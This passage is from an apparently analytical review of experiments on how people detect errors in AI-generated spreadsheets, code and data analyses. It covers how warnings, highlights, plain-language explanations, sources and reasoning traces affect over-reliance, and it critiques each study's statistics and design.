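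Inexperienced users may have reacted too strongly to the reminder. Six people in the reminder group had used Excel for less than a year. Going by the published averages, they found 4.5 faults each but also marked 4.5 correct formulas as faulty. The other 13 found 7.07 faults on average and wrongly marked 2.53 correct formulas, about as many as experienced people in the control group. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a general warning is least likely to be enough for beginners, because it leaves them to work out which formulas are wrong.

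Even with the reminder, the tool was not clearly better than no tool. The difference of 0.66 faults between the reminder group and the control group is not significant (p = 0.422), and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about one fault fewer to 2.3 more. The reminder removed the harm the tool had done, but it is unclear whether the tool then helped in this set-up.

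### How much depends on the set-up

Mukhtar and colleagues deliberately made SmellChecker miss five of the nine faults, and this choice determined whether stopping early was harmful. Users who mark only what a tool flags find fewer faults than they would without it only if the tool flags a smaller share than people find unaided. In the experiment, SmellChecker flagged 44% of the faults, while the control group found 62% without it. If SmellChecker had flagged six faults, people who stopped there would have found more than the control group did, and probably in less time.

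The figure of 62% is typical of people working alone. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and they caught 63%. In 2010, Aurigemma and Panko compared human inspectors with the older automatic checkers built into spreadsheet software, and according to Mukhtar and colleagues' summary, the humans did much better. A current language model may well flag more than 60% of mechanical faults, such as a sum that leaves out a row, but it is less likely to catch a fault that comes from misunderstanding what the user wanted, particularly if the same model wrote the formula. Counting faults also gives them all equal weight, although one missed fault can do more damage than several trivial ones.

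The experiment was also artificial in that SmellChecker never coloured a correct formula. The researchers left out such false flags to keep the experiment manageable, but real tools produce them. False flags could make people trust the tool less and search more widely, and they could also lead to commission errors. The experiment provides no data on either possibility.

The reminder was also a good hint that there might be more faults, since there were five more. In a workbook where the tool had caught every fault, the same message would have produced only extra work and false alarms.

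Finally, participants received a flat £7 however many faults they found, and the coloured cells gave them an acceptable place to stop. An accountant responsible for the budget has more reason to keep looking. But the participants knew they were supposed to find faults, while most people who open a spreadsheet at work are trying to do something else.

### Professional programmers with an AI reviewer

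A language model's list of problems can narrow people's attention in the same way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 programmers, nearly all working professionals, to review short programs containing planted problems. The programmers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend.

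On average, GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems. When programmers started from these reviews, their final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone, so they added little to what GPT-4 had found. They kept 89% of the problems it reported and mostly commented on the same parts of the code. Across 24 reviews in each condition, people working alone commented on 484 different lines, and people starting from GPT-4's review commented on 371. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including one in a program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

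Unlike the spreadsheet users, these programmers found no fewer faults with help than without it. But they didn't save time, because they checked the comments they received. Even when the researchers gave them a list of every planted problem, presented as computer-generated, reading and verifying it took about as long as reviewing the code from scratch.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human has finished, so that it can't influence where the human looks for faults. Programmers may not like this. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they find more faults that way.

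### Highlighting what the model is unsure about

An assistant could also mark the parts of its own output that are most likely to be wrong. A language model writes code as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each possible token a probability. Highlighting low-probability tokens seems a natural way to direct the user's attention.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 employees of a large American technology company who knew Python. Each participant had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises, and started each one from a faulty solution by OpenAI's Codex. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that most programmers in an earlier group had changed when repairing the same code.

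| Highlights | Average time (minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 | 30.0% |
| Tokens that others had edited | 8.61 | 50.0% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help. A token often has a low probability only because the model had several good options, such as different names for a variable. People finished faster with highlights based on edits than with the probability highlights, although the differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The edit highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already repaired the same three programs. A product that has to predict edits to new code would probably do worse.

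Highlighting made people more likely to change the marked code. With edit-based highlights, 35% of the marked tokens survived unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlights. There is no sign that programmers neglected the rest. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a survival rate of about 87% for the other tokens, with or without highlights. One likely reason is that these programmers could run tests, and a failed test showed them that something was still wrong, whereas the spreadsheet users had no comparable check.

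In an exercise on converting numbers to base 7, Codex's solution added a stray 0 to every answer and lacked the code for one special case. The edit-based highlights marked the 0, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, which did not cover the special case. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted their solution without handling that case. Three of the ten with probability highlights and two of the 11 with none did the same, so the highlights may not have caused the omission.

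Highlights can't mark code that is missing. The formula for the Acme orders is wrong because it lacks a step to remove stray spaces, but every token in it is sensible, so highlighting would not reveal the error. Several participants nonetheless assumed that unmarked code was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one said. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlighting may shift people's over-reliance from the code to the highlights.

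Codex is long out of date, but more recent work also finds that token probabilities are a poor guide to errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examines the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. On one benchmark, two open models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder, were more confident about these tokens in wrong programs than in correct ones. Highlights based on confidence would therefore tend to flag wrong programs less often than correct ones.

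Other researchers are trying to predict errors directly. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained small models to estimate which lines of a larger model's code would need editing. Their best predictions had a skill score of about 0.2, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average edit rate and 1 is perfect. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a way to handle missing code. When a repair inserts something new, the method labels the line after the gap as faulty, so a model trained on these labels could learn to highlight code next to an omission. Better predictions would make highlights more useful, but wouldn't by themselves stop people from trusting unmarked code.

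### Warnings, and whether they keep working

Chatbots usually carry a standing warning that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a warning on 400 Americans. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

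One group saw the plain advice. Another saw each piece of advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and the last saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions and counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice (r) | Accepted wrong advice (w) | r/w |
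|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A higher ratio of r to w means people were better at telling right advice from wrong. Only the disclaimer raised it significantly (p = 0.04). The highlights reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to accept less of the good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. This trade-off matters more when an assistant is usually right. If 90% of the advice in 1,000 such disagreements were correct and the rates in the table still applied, people with highlights would accept 18 fewer wrong answers and 126 fewer right ones than people with plain advice.

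The case for the disclaimer is weaker than the table suggests. None of the three changes improved the ratio for the jars, and none significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the plain version 12 times across the two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. The tasks also did not involve programming. In a later experiment on plain-language explanations of programs, business users still missed flaws after a warning.

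A label that only identifies where code came from may help even less. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which some of the code shown to reviewers was labeled as AI-generated. As the title indicates, the label made reviewers take longer, but they did not examine the code more closely.

Neither Mukhtar and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues tested whether a warning still works after people have seen it many times. The SmellChecker participants saw the box and the closing message during a single task. The disclaimer appeared on four answers in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Someone who uses a spreadsheet agent every day might see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect the warning's effect to fade through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that rarely turn out to matter.

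Ignoring such a warning can be sensible. In the SmellChecker experiment, the reminder group spent 4.46 minutes longer than the tool-only group. If a better tool left a fault in only one workbook out of 50, a user who always obeyed the reminder would spend nearly four extra hours checking all 50 to find the faulty one. Many people would stop checking long before that and miss the fault.

Bo and colleagues suggest varying the warning or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option would keep the warning rare enough to notice, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the assistant is likely to be wrong. Users may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that the output is safe.

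## Whether non-programmers can find mistakes from a plain-language explanation

People who can't read code can still read a plain-language description of it. After analysing a company's sales, an assistant can explain which data it used, what it calculated and what it found. A sales manager who doesn't know Python can then object that the analysis doesn't account for Christmas.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether business professionals can catch mistakes from a plain-language explanation. The ten participants in their first survey all worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. Of 26 marketing and sales professionals, 18 said they already analysed data with tools like ChatGPT every day or every week.

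Virk and Liu had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, carry out eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. The model revised its code until it ran without errors, then described its methods and results. Participants saw only these descriptions, which the researchers had checked by hand and corrected where necessary to make them accurate, complete and understandable to a non-technical reader. In this respect the test was easier than real life, because ordinary users don't get descriptions checked by an expert.

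Virk and Liu also encouraged participants to be suspicious. In a highlighted note on every task, they told participants that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants first restated the AI's method in their own words, then listed everything wrong with it. They received $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

### What the marketing professionals found

Every answer had at least one flaw. The table gives an example flaw for each task and the knowledge that could reveal it. "Careful reading" means a reader could find the flaw without knowing anything about data science or marketing. The last column gives Virk and Liu's judgement of whether missing the flaw would lead directly to a bad decision.

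| Task | Example of a flaw | Knowledge that could reveal it | Leads to a bad decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add new variables that help predict sales | No variable for the delayed effect of marketing | Data science, marketing | No |
| 2. Choose the model that best predicts sales | Accuracy given in a form that is hard to interpret | Data science, careful reading | Yes |
| 3. Adjust the factors that drive sales to maximize them | Adjusts the competition's online impressions, which the company can't control | Marketing | Yes |
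| 4. Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Data science, careful reading | Yes |
| 5. Explain why similar weeks had different sales | Blames outside factors but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Data science, marketing | No |
| 6. Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales only with the same week's marketing | Data science | Yes |
| 7. Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing | No |
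| 8. Find how promotions and discounts affect sales | Assumes that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Data science, marketing | Yes |

Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some of the flaws that could lead to a bad decision. Most participants missed that the explanation of sales peaks ignored the time of year, although marketers plan around holidays. Participants were better at noticing errors in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. In the first task, no one named a variable that the AI should have added.

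Some participants approved of the method in general terms without examining its details. In the second task, the AI had compared two prediction models and picked the one with the lower mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales), which was about 133,936,095. A marketing associate thought that comparing two models "seemed to be a productive idea." But the figure means little to a manager. Its square root is about 11,573, so predictions were typically off by roughly that amount. Whether this is acceptable depends on how large weekly sales are, and the AI's answer showed only that one model was better than the other. A chief marketing officer came closer to identifying this problem, complaining that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results."

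Participants also made invalid criticisms. The AI had used 80% of the data to build its model and 20% to test it, and one manager objected that it should have used more data for testing than for building. The test did cover only five or six of the 27 weeks, which is very few, but the manager's change would have left too little data to build the model.

Virk and Liu conclude that people without technical training can identify some technical flaws, because 72.2% of the flaws participants found involved technical content. 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% required knowledge of neither, with some flaws counted in more than one category. Virk and Liu report 79 flaws in total, but 33.3% of 79 is 26.3 and 40.7% is 32.2, which aren't whole numbers. The only total up to 79 that fits all three percentages is 54 (39, 18 and 22 flaws). Perhaps participants named 54 different flaws and mentioned some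 more than once, but Virk and Liu do not explain the discrepancy.

The shares are weak evidence of technical skill whichever total is used. Six of the eight flaws in the table involve data science, so even people who picked flaws at random would mostly find technical ones. To measure skill, we would need to know how many flaws of each kind people missed. Because every answer was flawed, the survey also can't show how often participants would have criticized a sound analysis.

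### Separate steps and alternatives

All ten participants missed another supposed flaw in the third task. The AI considered only values within their past range, although a company could spend more on advertising than ever before. Virk and Liu wondered why no one objected, since this takes no technical knowledge. But participants who accepted the limit were not clearly wrong, because the task asked for "reasonable ranges" and predictions become unreliable outside the range of past data. The model from the second task, a random forest, averages past results, so it can't predict sales higher than any in its data.

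Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook the AI's decisions when these are described in a paragraph, or can't think of alternatives to them. In a second survey, 18 new participants each judged four answers laid out as separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives under every step. For example, under the step that used mean squared error, the answer listed two other measures of accuracy, with the strengths and weaknesses of each.

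The layout made the clearest difference on the pricing task. The AI had to find how far sales would rise above average at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Suppose average sales are $400,000 a week, and the model would predict $440,000 at $1,000 and $470,000 at $900. Testing only $1,000 gives a predicted gain of $40,000 and misses the $70,000 gain at $900. A reader only has to compare the range in the request with the single price in the answer to notice the flaw.

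| Form of the answer | People who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 (44%) |

A step that mentions only $1,000 is easier to notice on its own than in the middle of a paragraph. But the groups are very small, and both differences could be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.14 for steps against paragraphs and p = 0.13 for steps with alternatives against steps without them. This was the only flaw for which separate steps made a substantial difference, and with so many flaws, one large difference could easily appear by chance. The comparison with paragraphs is especially weak because the second survey used new AI answers as well as new participants.

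Listing alternatives had mixed effects. On tasks 2, 4 and 8, people found more flaws when no alternatives were listed. Virk and Liu think the alternatives on those tasks were too technical, while the flaws were fairly simple. A reader trying to work out whether another statistical method would be better may not notice that the AI tested only one price. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical and too focused on method.

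On tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, people who saw a list of alternatives, or other things the AI could have done, found the most flaws by a large margin. These flaws were mostly unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives made people think harder about the whole answer. Such a list may also prompt readers to ask what else is missing, even if they can't judge the items on it. This would fit tasks 1, 5 and 7, where the example flaws are all omissions, such as the missing holidays. With nine people per group, both explanations are tentative.

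People also differed widely in how well they recognized when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, regardless of their professional experience or how long they spent on the task.

### Did participants trust the AI too much?

Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence can't explain the missed flaws, because they had warned participants, asked them to find mistakes and offered a bonus. They think participants struggled to apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar technical method.

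Some of the evidence supports them. The manager who wanted a larger test was looking for mistakes but misunderstood the method. If the improvement on the pricing task was real, layout must have mattered as well as trust, because the improvement occurred among people who had received the same warning as the first group. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), who reviewed research on computer support for decisions, also caution that the term "over-reliance" can obscure the real causes of an error. Someone who misses a flaw may have looked for it and failed to find it.

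But the argument does not rule out overconfidence, because a person can believe that AI often makes mistakes and still trust a particular answer. Virk and Liu did not measure how much participants trusted the answers or how sure they were of their own judgements. Several times, participants found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied. The bonus was also a weak incentive for anyone who didn't expect to finish in the top three.

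Other experiments suggest that people still trust AI a good deal after a warning. People who saw the disclaimer tested by Bo and colleagues still accepted 44% of the wrong advice on logic questions. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied 500 people's views on using language models for health information. Those who read a detailed account of the risks trusted the models less than those who saw only a general disclaimer (d = −0.45), so the disclaimer had not reduced trust as far as a warning could. But the detailed account did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

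Virk and Liu also had no unwarned group, so it is unclear whether participants would have found even fewer flaws without the warning. In the spreadsheet experiment by Mukhtar and colleagues, people who saw a reminder found more faults than others with the same tool. One likely reason is that they could open any formula and compare it with its neighbours. Virk and Liu's participants had only a description, so however suspicious they were, they could not look at the weekly sales or try a price of $900. A warning may help most when people can act on it, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

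A survey could settle the question by giving only half the participants the warning, including some correct analyses, and asking people how sure they were of each judgment.

### Better results from short explanations

Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) report a more encouraging result in *IntelliExplain*, though with students instead of business professionals. Twenty undergraduates tried to get GPT-3.5 to correct its own code in ten SQL tasks and ten Python tasks. Eighteen had never used SQL, and 19 had taken an introductory Python course. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so every task began with faulty code. Ten students used an ordinary chat with GPT-3.5, and the other ten used IntelliExplain, a tool built on the same model.

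Students in the ordinary chat usually asked for a line-by-line explanation. GPT-3.5's explanations generally matched the code, but they were long and full of terms such as JOIN and "recursion". Half of these students said they had trouble with the length and complexity.

IntelliExplain gives shorter explanations. For SQL, it turns the code back into a question phrased like the user's own. One question was how many different left-handed players had won matches at the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The restated question was about left-handed winners whose opponents were *not* left-handed. A user who knows no SQL can compare the two and see that the code has an extra condition. For Python, the tool describes the program's logic in a few sentences.

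| | Ordinary chat | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| SQL tasks solved | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| Python tasks solved | 26.4% | 51.8% |
| Average time per SQL task | 148 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per Python task | 181 seconds | 153 seconds |

Students with IntelliExplain solved about twice as many tasks in less time, but still failed at nearly four-fifths of the SQL tasks. The SQL improvement is also uncertain. The published p-values for tasks solved, 0.042 for SQL and 0.021 for Python, match one-tailed tests. A standard two-tailed test would double them to 0.084 and 0.042, leaving only the Python result below the usual 5% threshold.

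Yan and colleagues also checked whether the explanations gave enough information to reveal the errors. All the first explanations described the code accurately, but only five of the ten for SQL and seven of the ten for Python revealed what was wrong. The shares were similar in a larger sample of faulty programs, at about 52% for SQL and 67% for Python. An accurate explanation can therefore omit the detail that matters. For example, "This formula adds up the orders from Acme" is a fair description of the formula that left out an order because of a stray space. One remedy is to let users inspect the intermediate results of each step as well, as *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) does.

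IntelliExplain's users had another advantage, because the tool ran the code and displayed the result. The ordinary chat did not, and when students asked GPT-3.5 to simulate running the code, it sometimes made up a result that matched the expected one. The Python tasks also came with test cases and their correct outputs, so IntelliExplain's users could see when the code failed. Seven of the ten looked at these results first and studied the explanation only if something was wrong.

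These students used the explanation mainly to locate an error they already knew about, and it seems to have helped. In Python, 64% of their corrections accurately identified the problem, compared with 42% in the ordinary chat. Virk and Liu's participants had a harder job because they had to discover from the description alone that there was an error. The Python tasks were also more precise, since a program either returns the required output for a given input or doesn't, while a question like "Why are there sudden peaks in sales?" has no definitive answer to check against.

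The researchers tried IntelliExplain with GPT-4 on one further participant, who had never programmed. This participant solved 30% of the SQL tasks and 50% of the Python tasks. This shows that the tool works with a stronger model, but one participant is too few to measure how much the stronger model helps.

### Reading the description or trying the program

YM, Ganesan and colleagues (2023), in *PwR*, tested a plain-language summary that changes as the user builds a program. Fourteen Microsoft staff used a GPT-4-based tool to create chatbots by typing instructions. After each instruction, the tool updated its summary of the facts the chatbot should know, the rules it should follow and the values it should track, such as a quiz player's score.

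Twelve of the 14 participants said the summary improved their understanding. One participant wanted a quiz to award 100 points for the first correct answer, 200 for the second, 300 for the third and so on. According to the summary, the chatbot would award 100 points for the first question and 200 for each later one. He noticed the difference and corrected the rule.

But that participant was an intermediate programmer, and only three of the 14 were novices. Two of the novices ignored the summary, although it was in English. They gave an instruction, tried the chatbot and then gave another. One of them did not see why a score should be called a "variable" and said of the summary, "I don't understand it." The third novice checked the summary after each message to confirm that the tool had taken in the instruction. The positive ratings show that most users liked the summary, but YM and colleagues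 had no comparison group and did not count how many mistakes people found, so the ratings don't show whether it helped them find errors.

Trying a program is a good strategy when its failures are easy to see. One participant thought she had told her chatbot to move on to the next question automatically, but when she tried it, the chatbot stopped after each answer. She then checked the summary and found that she had never given the instruction. As in the Python tasks, the explanation helped to find the cause of a failure that was already visible.

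Even with a chatbot, trying it out reveals only some of the errors. An expert programmer noticed that his quiz sometimes labelled the options with numbers and sometimes with letters, and said he would have missed this with less testing. A sales analysis is harder to test this way. An analysis that overlooks the best price still produces a believable number, and the company would have to change its prices to find out it could have done better.

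### Can business knowledge replace programming knowledge?

Business knowledge helps most when a result looks odd to the user, as the number of flights did to an analyst in Gu and colleagues' study. In Virk and Liu's tasks, the results were often plausible or too abstract to compare with experience. For example, a marketing manager who knows how sales behave before Christmas may not know what a mean squared error of 134 million means.

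Users may also fail to connect what they know to the description of a method. Suppose advertising in one week raises sales two weeks later. An analysis that compares each week's advertising with the same week's sales could find no effect. Virk and Liu classify this flaw, from the sixth task, as purely technical. But a marketer who knows that advertising takes time to work could spot it if they realized that "the correlation between sales and advertising" compares figures from the same week. A description that said so might let the marketer object without any training in statistics.

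Users can't find an error that the explanation leaves out, however well they know the business. Virk and Liu deliberately excluded mistakes that appear only in the code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. They argue that assistants must stop making these mistakes before non-programmers can use the assistants safely. Until then, users can catch some of these mistakes by checking the result.

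The survey included no programmers, so it can't show how much better they would have done. All participants had a marketing background, so it is also unclear how many flaws they found because of what they knew about marketing. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will find mistakes, since Gu and colleagues' analysts missed errors even when they could see the code and the data.

Virk and Liu acknowledge that participants might catch more mistakes in their usual work. The data came from an imaginary company, so no one could remember what had happened in a particular week. A manager who had run a large promotion in week 12 would question an analysis that attributed that week's sales to something else. General knowledge of marketing is a poor substitute for such memories, so the survey may underestimate how well people can find mistakes in analyses of their own data.

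Current models are far better than Llama 3.1 70B and would avoid many of the flaws in these tasks. But in the tests of financial workbooks, misread instructions and poor professional judgement still caused most of the leading agents' failures. A business user could in principle recognize such a mistake from a description of each choice in business terms, such as "I tested one price, $1,000." Virk and Liu also recommend charts, which several of their participants wanted. Charts would make some results easier to judge, but users can misread them, as the novices did in the study by Lee and colleagues.

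## What explanations do to accuracy and to confidence

The business professionals in Virk and Liu's study saw only an explanation, so the results can't show what an explanation adds to an answer. To find that out, researchers give one group an AI's answer alone and another group the same answer with an explanation. Most of these experiments use quiz questions or puzzles instead of formulas so that many ordinary internet users can take part. They measure how often people accept right answers (r) and wrong answers (w), and many also measure how confident people are.

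### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as real or fake with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to accept more of its answers improves their score, even if it doesn't help them recognize a wrong one.

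Bansal and colleagues picked tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

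The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the answer. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero. On the logic questions, this may have happened because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, so people who received a wrong answer also received a reasonable-sounding argument for it.

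The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes on their own. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have started to rely on the AI less.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a reason why explanations so often fail to help. (Vasconcelos also led the experiment on highlighting uncertain code.) They argue that people over-rely because checking doesn't seem worth the effort:

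1. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or solve the problem alone.
2. Accepting takes almost no effort, but it leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. Checking and solving take time and thought.
3. People weigh these costs against the benefit of being right, often without being aware of it, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile.
4. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. It saves little effort if the problem was easy to begin with, or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the problem.
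5. People check more when a right answer is worth more to them, with or without an explanation.

The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

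The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes, which took much longer to solve alone, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow, and people who received them over-relied about as much as people given no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

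Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account can explain the results of the experiment by Bansal's team. The reviews may have been so easy that an explanation saved little effort, and the written arguments for the logic questions may have been too complicated to make checking easier.

The account matches the earlier rule that a check is worth making when q × d × L > c, where q is the chance of an error, d is the chance of catching it, L is the harm it would do, and c is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers c. But a persuasive explanation can also lower the user's estimate of q, which gives them less reason to check.

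Suppose a user thinks a formula has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and a mistake would waste an hour. The user can then expect the check to save 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, and skips it if it takes eight. An explanation that shortens the check to three minutes makes it worthwhile, unless the explanation also lowers the user's estimate of the chance of error to 5%. The expected saving then falls to 2.4 minutes, and the user still skips the check.

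The mazes were an unusually favourable test because the path always revealed the error, whereas explanations of formulas often don't reveal errors. Comparing a description of the Acme formula with the request takes seconds, so c is low, but the comparison can't reveal the stray space, so d is zero.

### Sources, contradictions and length

Language models explain their answers without being asked, and their explanations are fluent even when the answers are wrong. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how this affects people in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta, whose responses came from tools running GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to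 sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers (r) | Agreed with wrong answers (w) | r/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both, but more so for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. With sources alone, it was 52.6%.

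Explanations and sources each raised people's confidence in their own answers, whether or not Theta was right. When Theta was wrong, people rated their confidence at 4.92 out of 7 with neither, 5.47 with an explanation and 5.43 with sources. Sources did, however, make people more accurate.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't use them. Since people chose whether to click, part of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

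Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if the contradictions did help people reject wrong answers, people still agreed with most of the wrong answers that came with them.

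Longer explanations also make people more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure." For the GPT-3.5 answers, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34.

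People gave higher ratings to answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase. In a related experiment, the models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the models' ordinary explanations didn't convey.

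Wording can convey some of a model's uncertainty. People trusted answers less when the wording expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

### Reasoning traces and arguments against the answer

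Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some products display this reasoning trace or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

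| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers (r) | Accepted wrong answers (w) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw the summary accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers in the group with no explanation. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw, which is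 that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement.

Most of these differences could also be due to chance. Each percentage for r or w is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and more when we account for each person making several judgements. Giving arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

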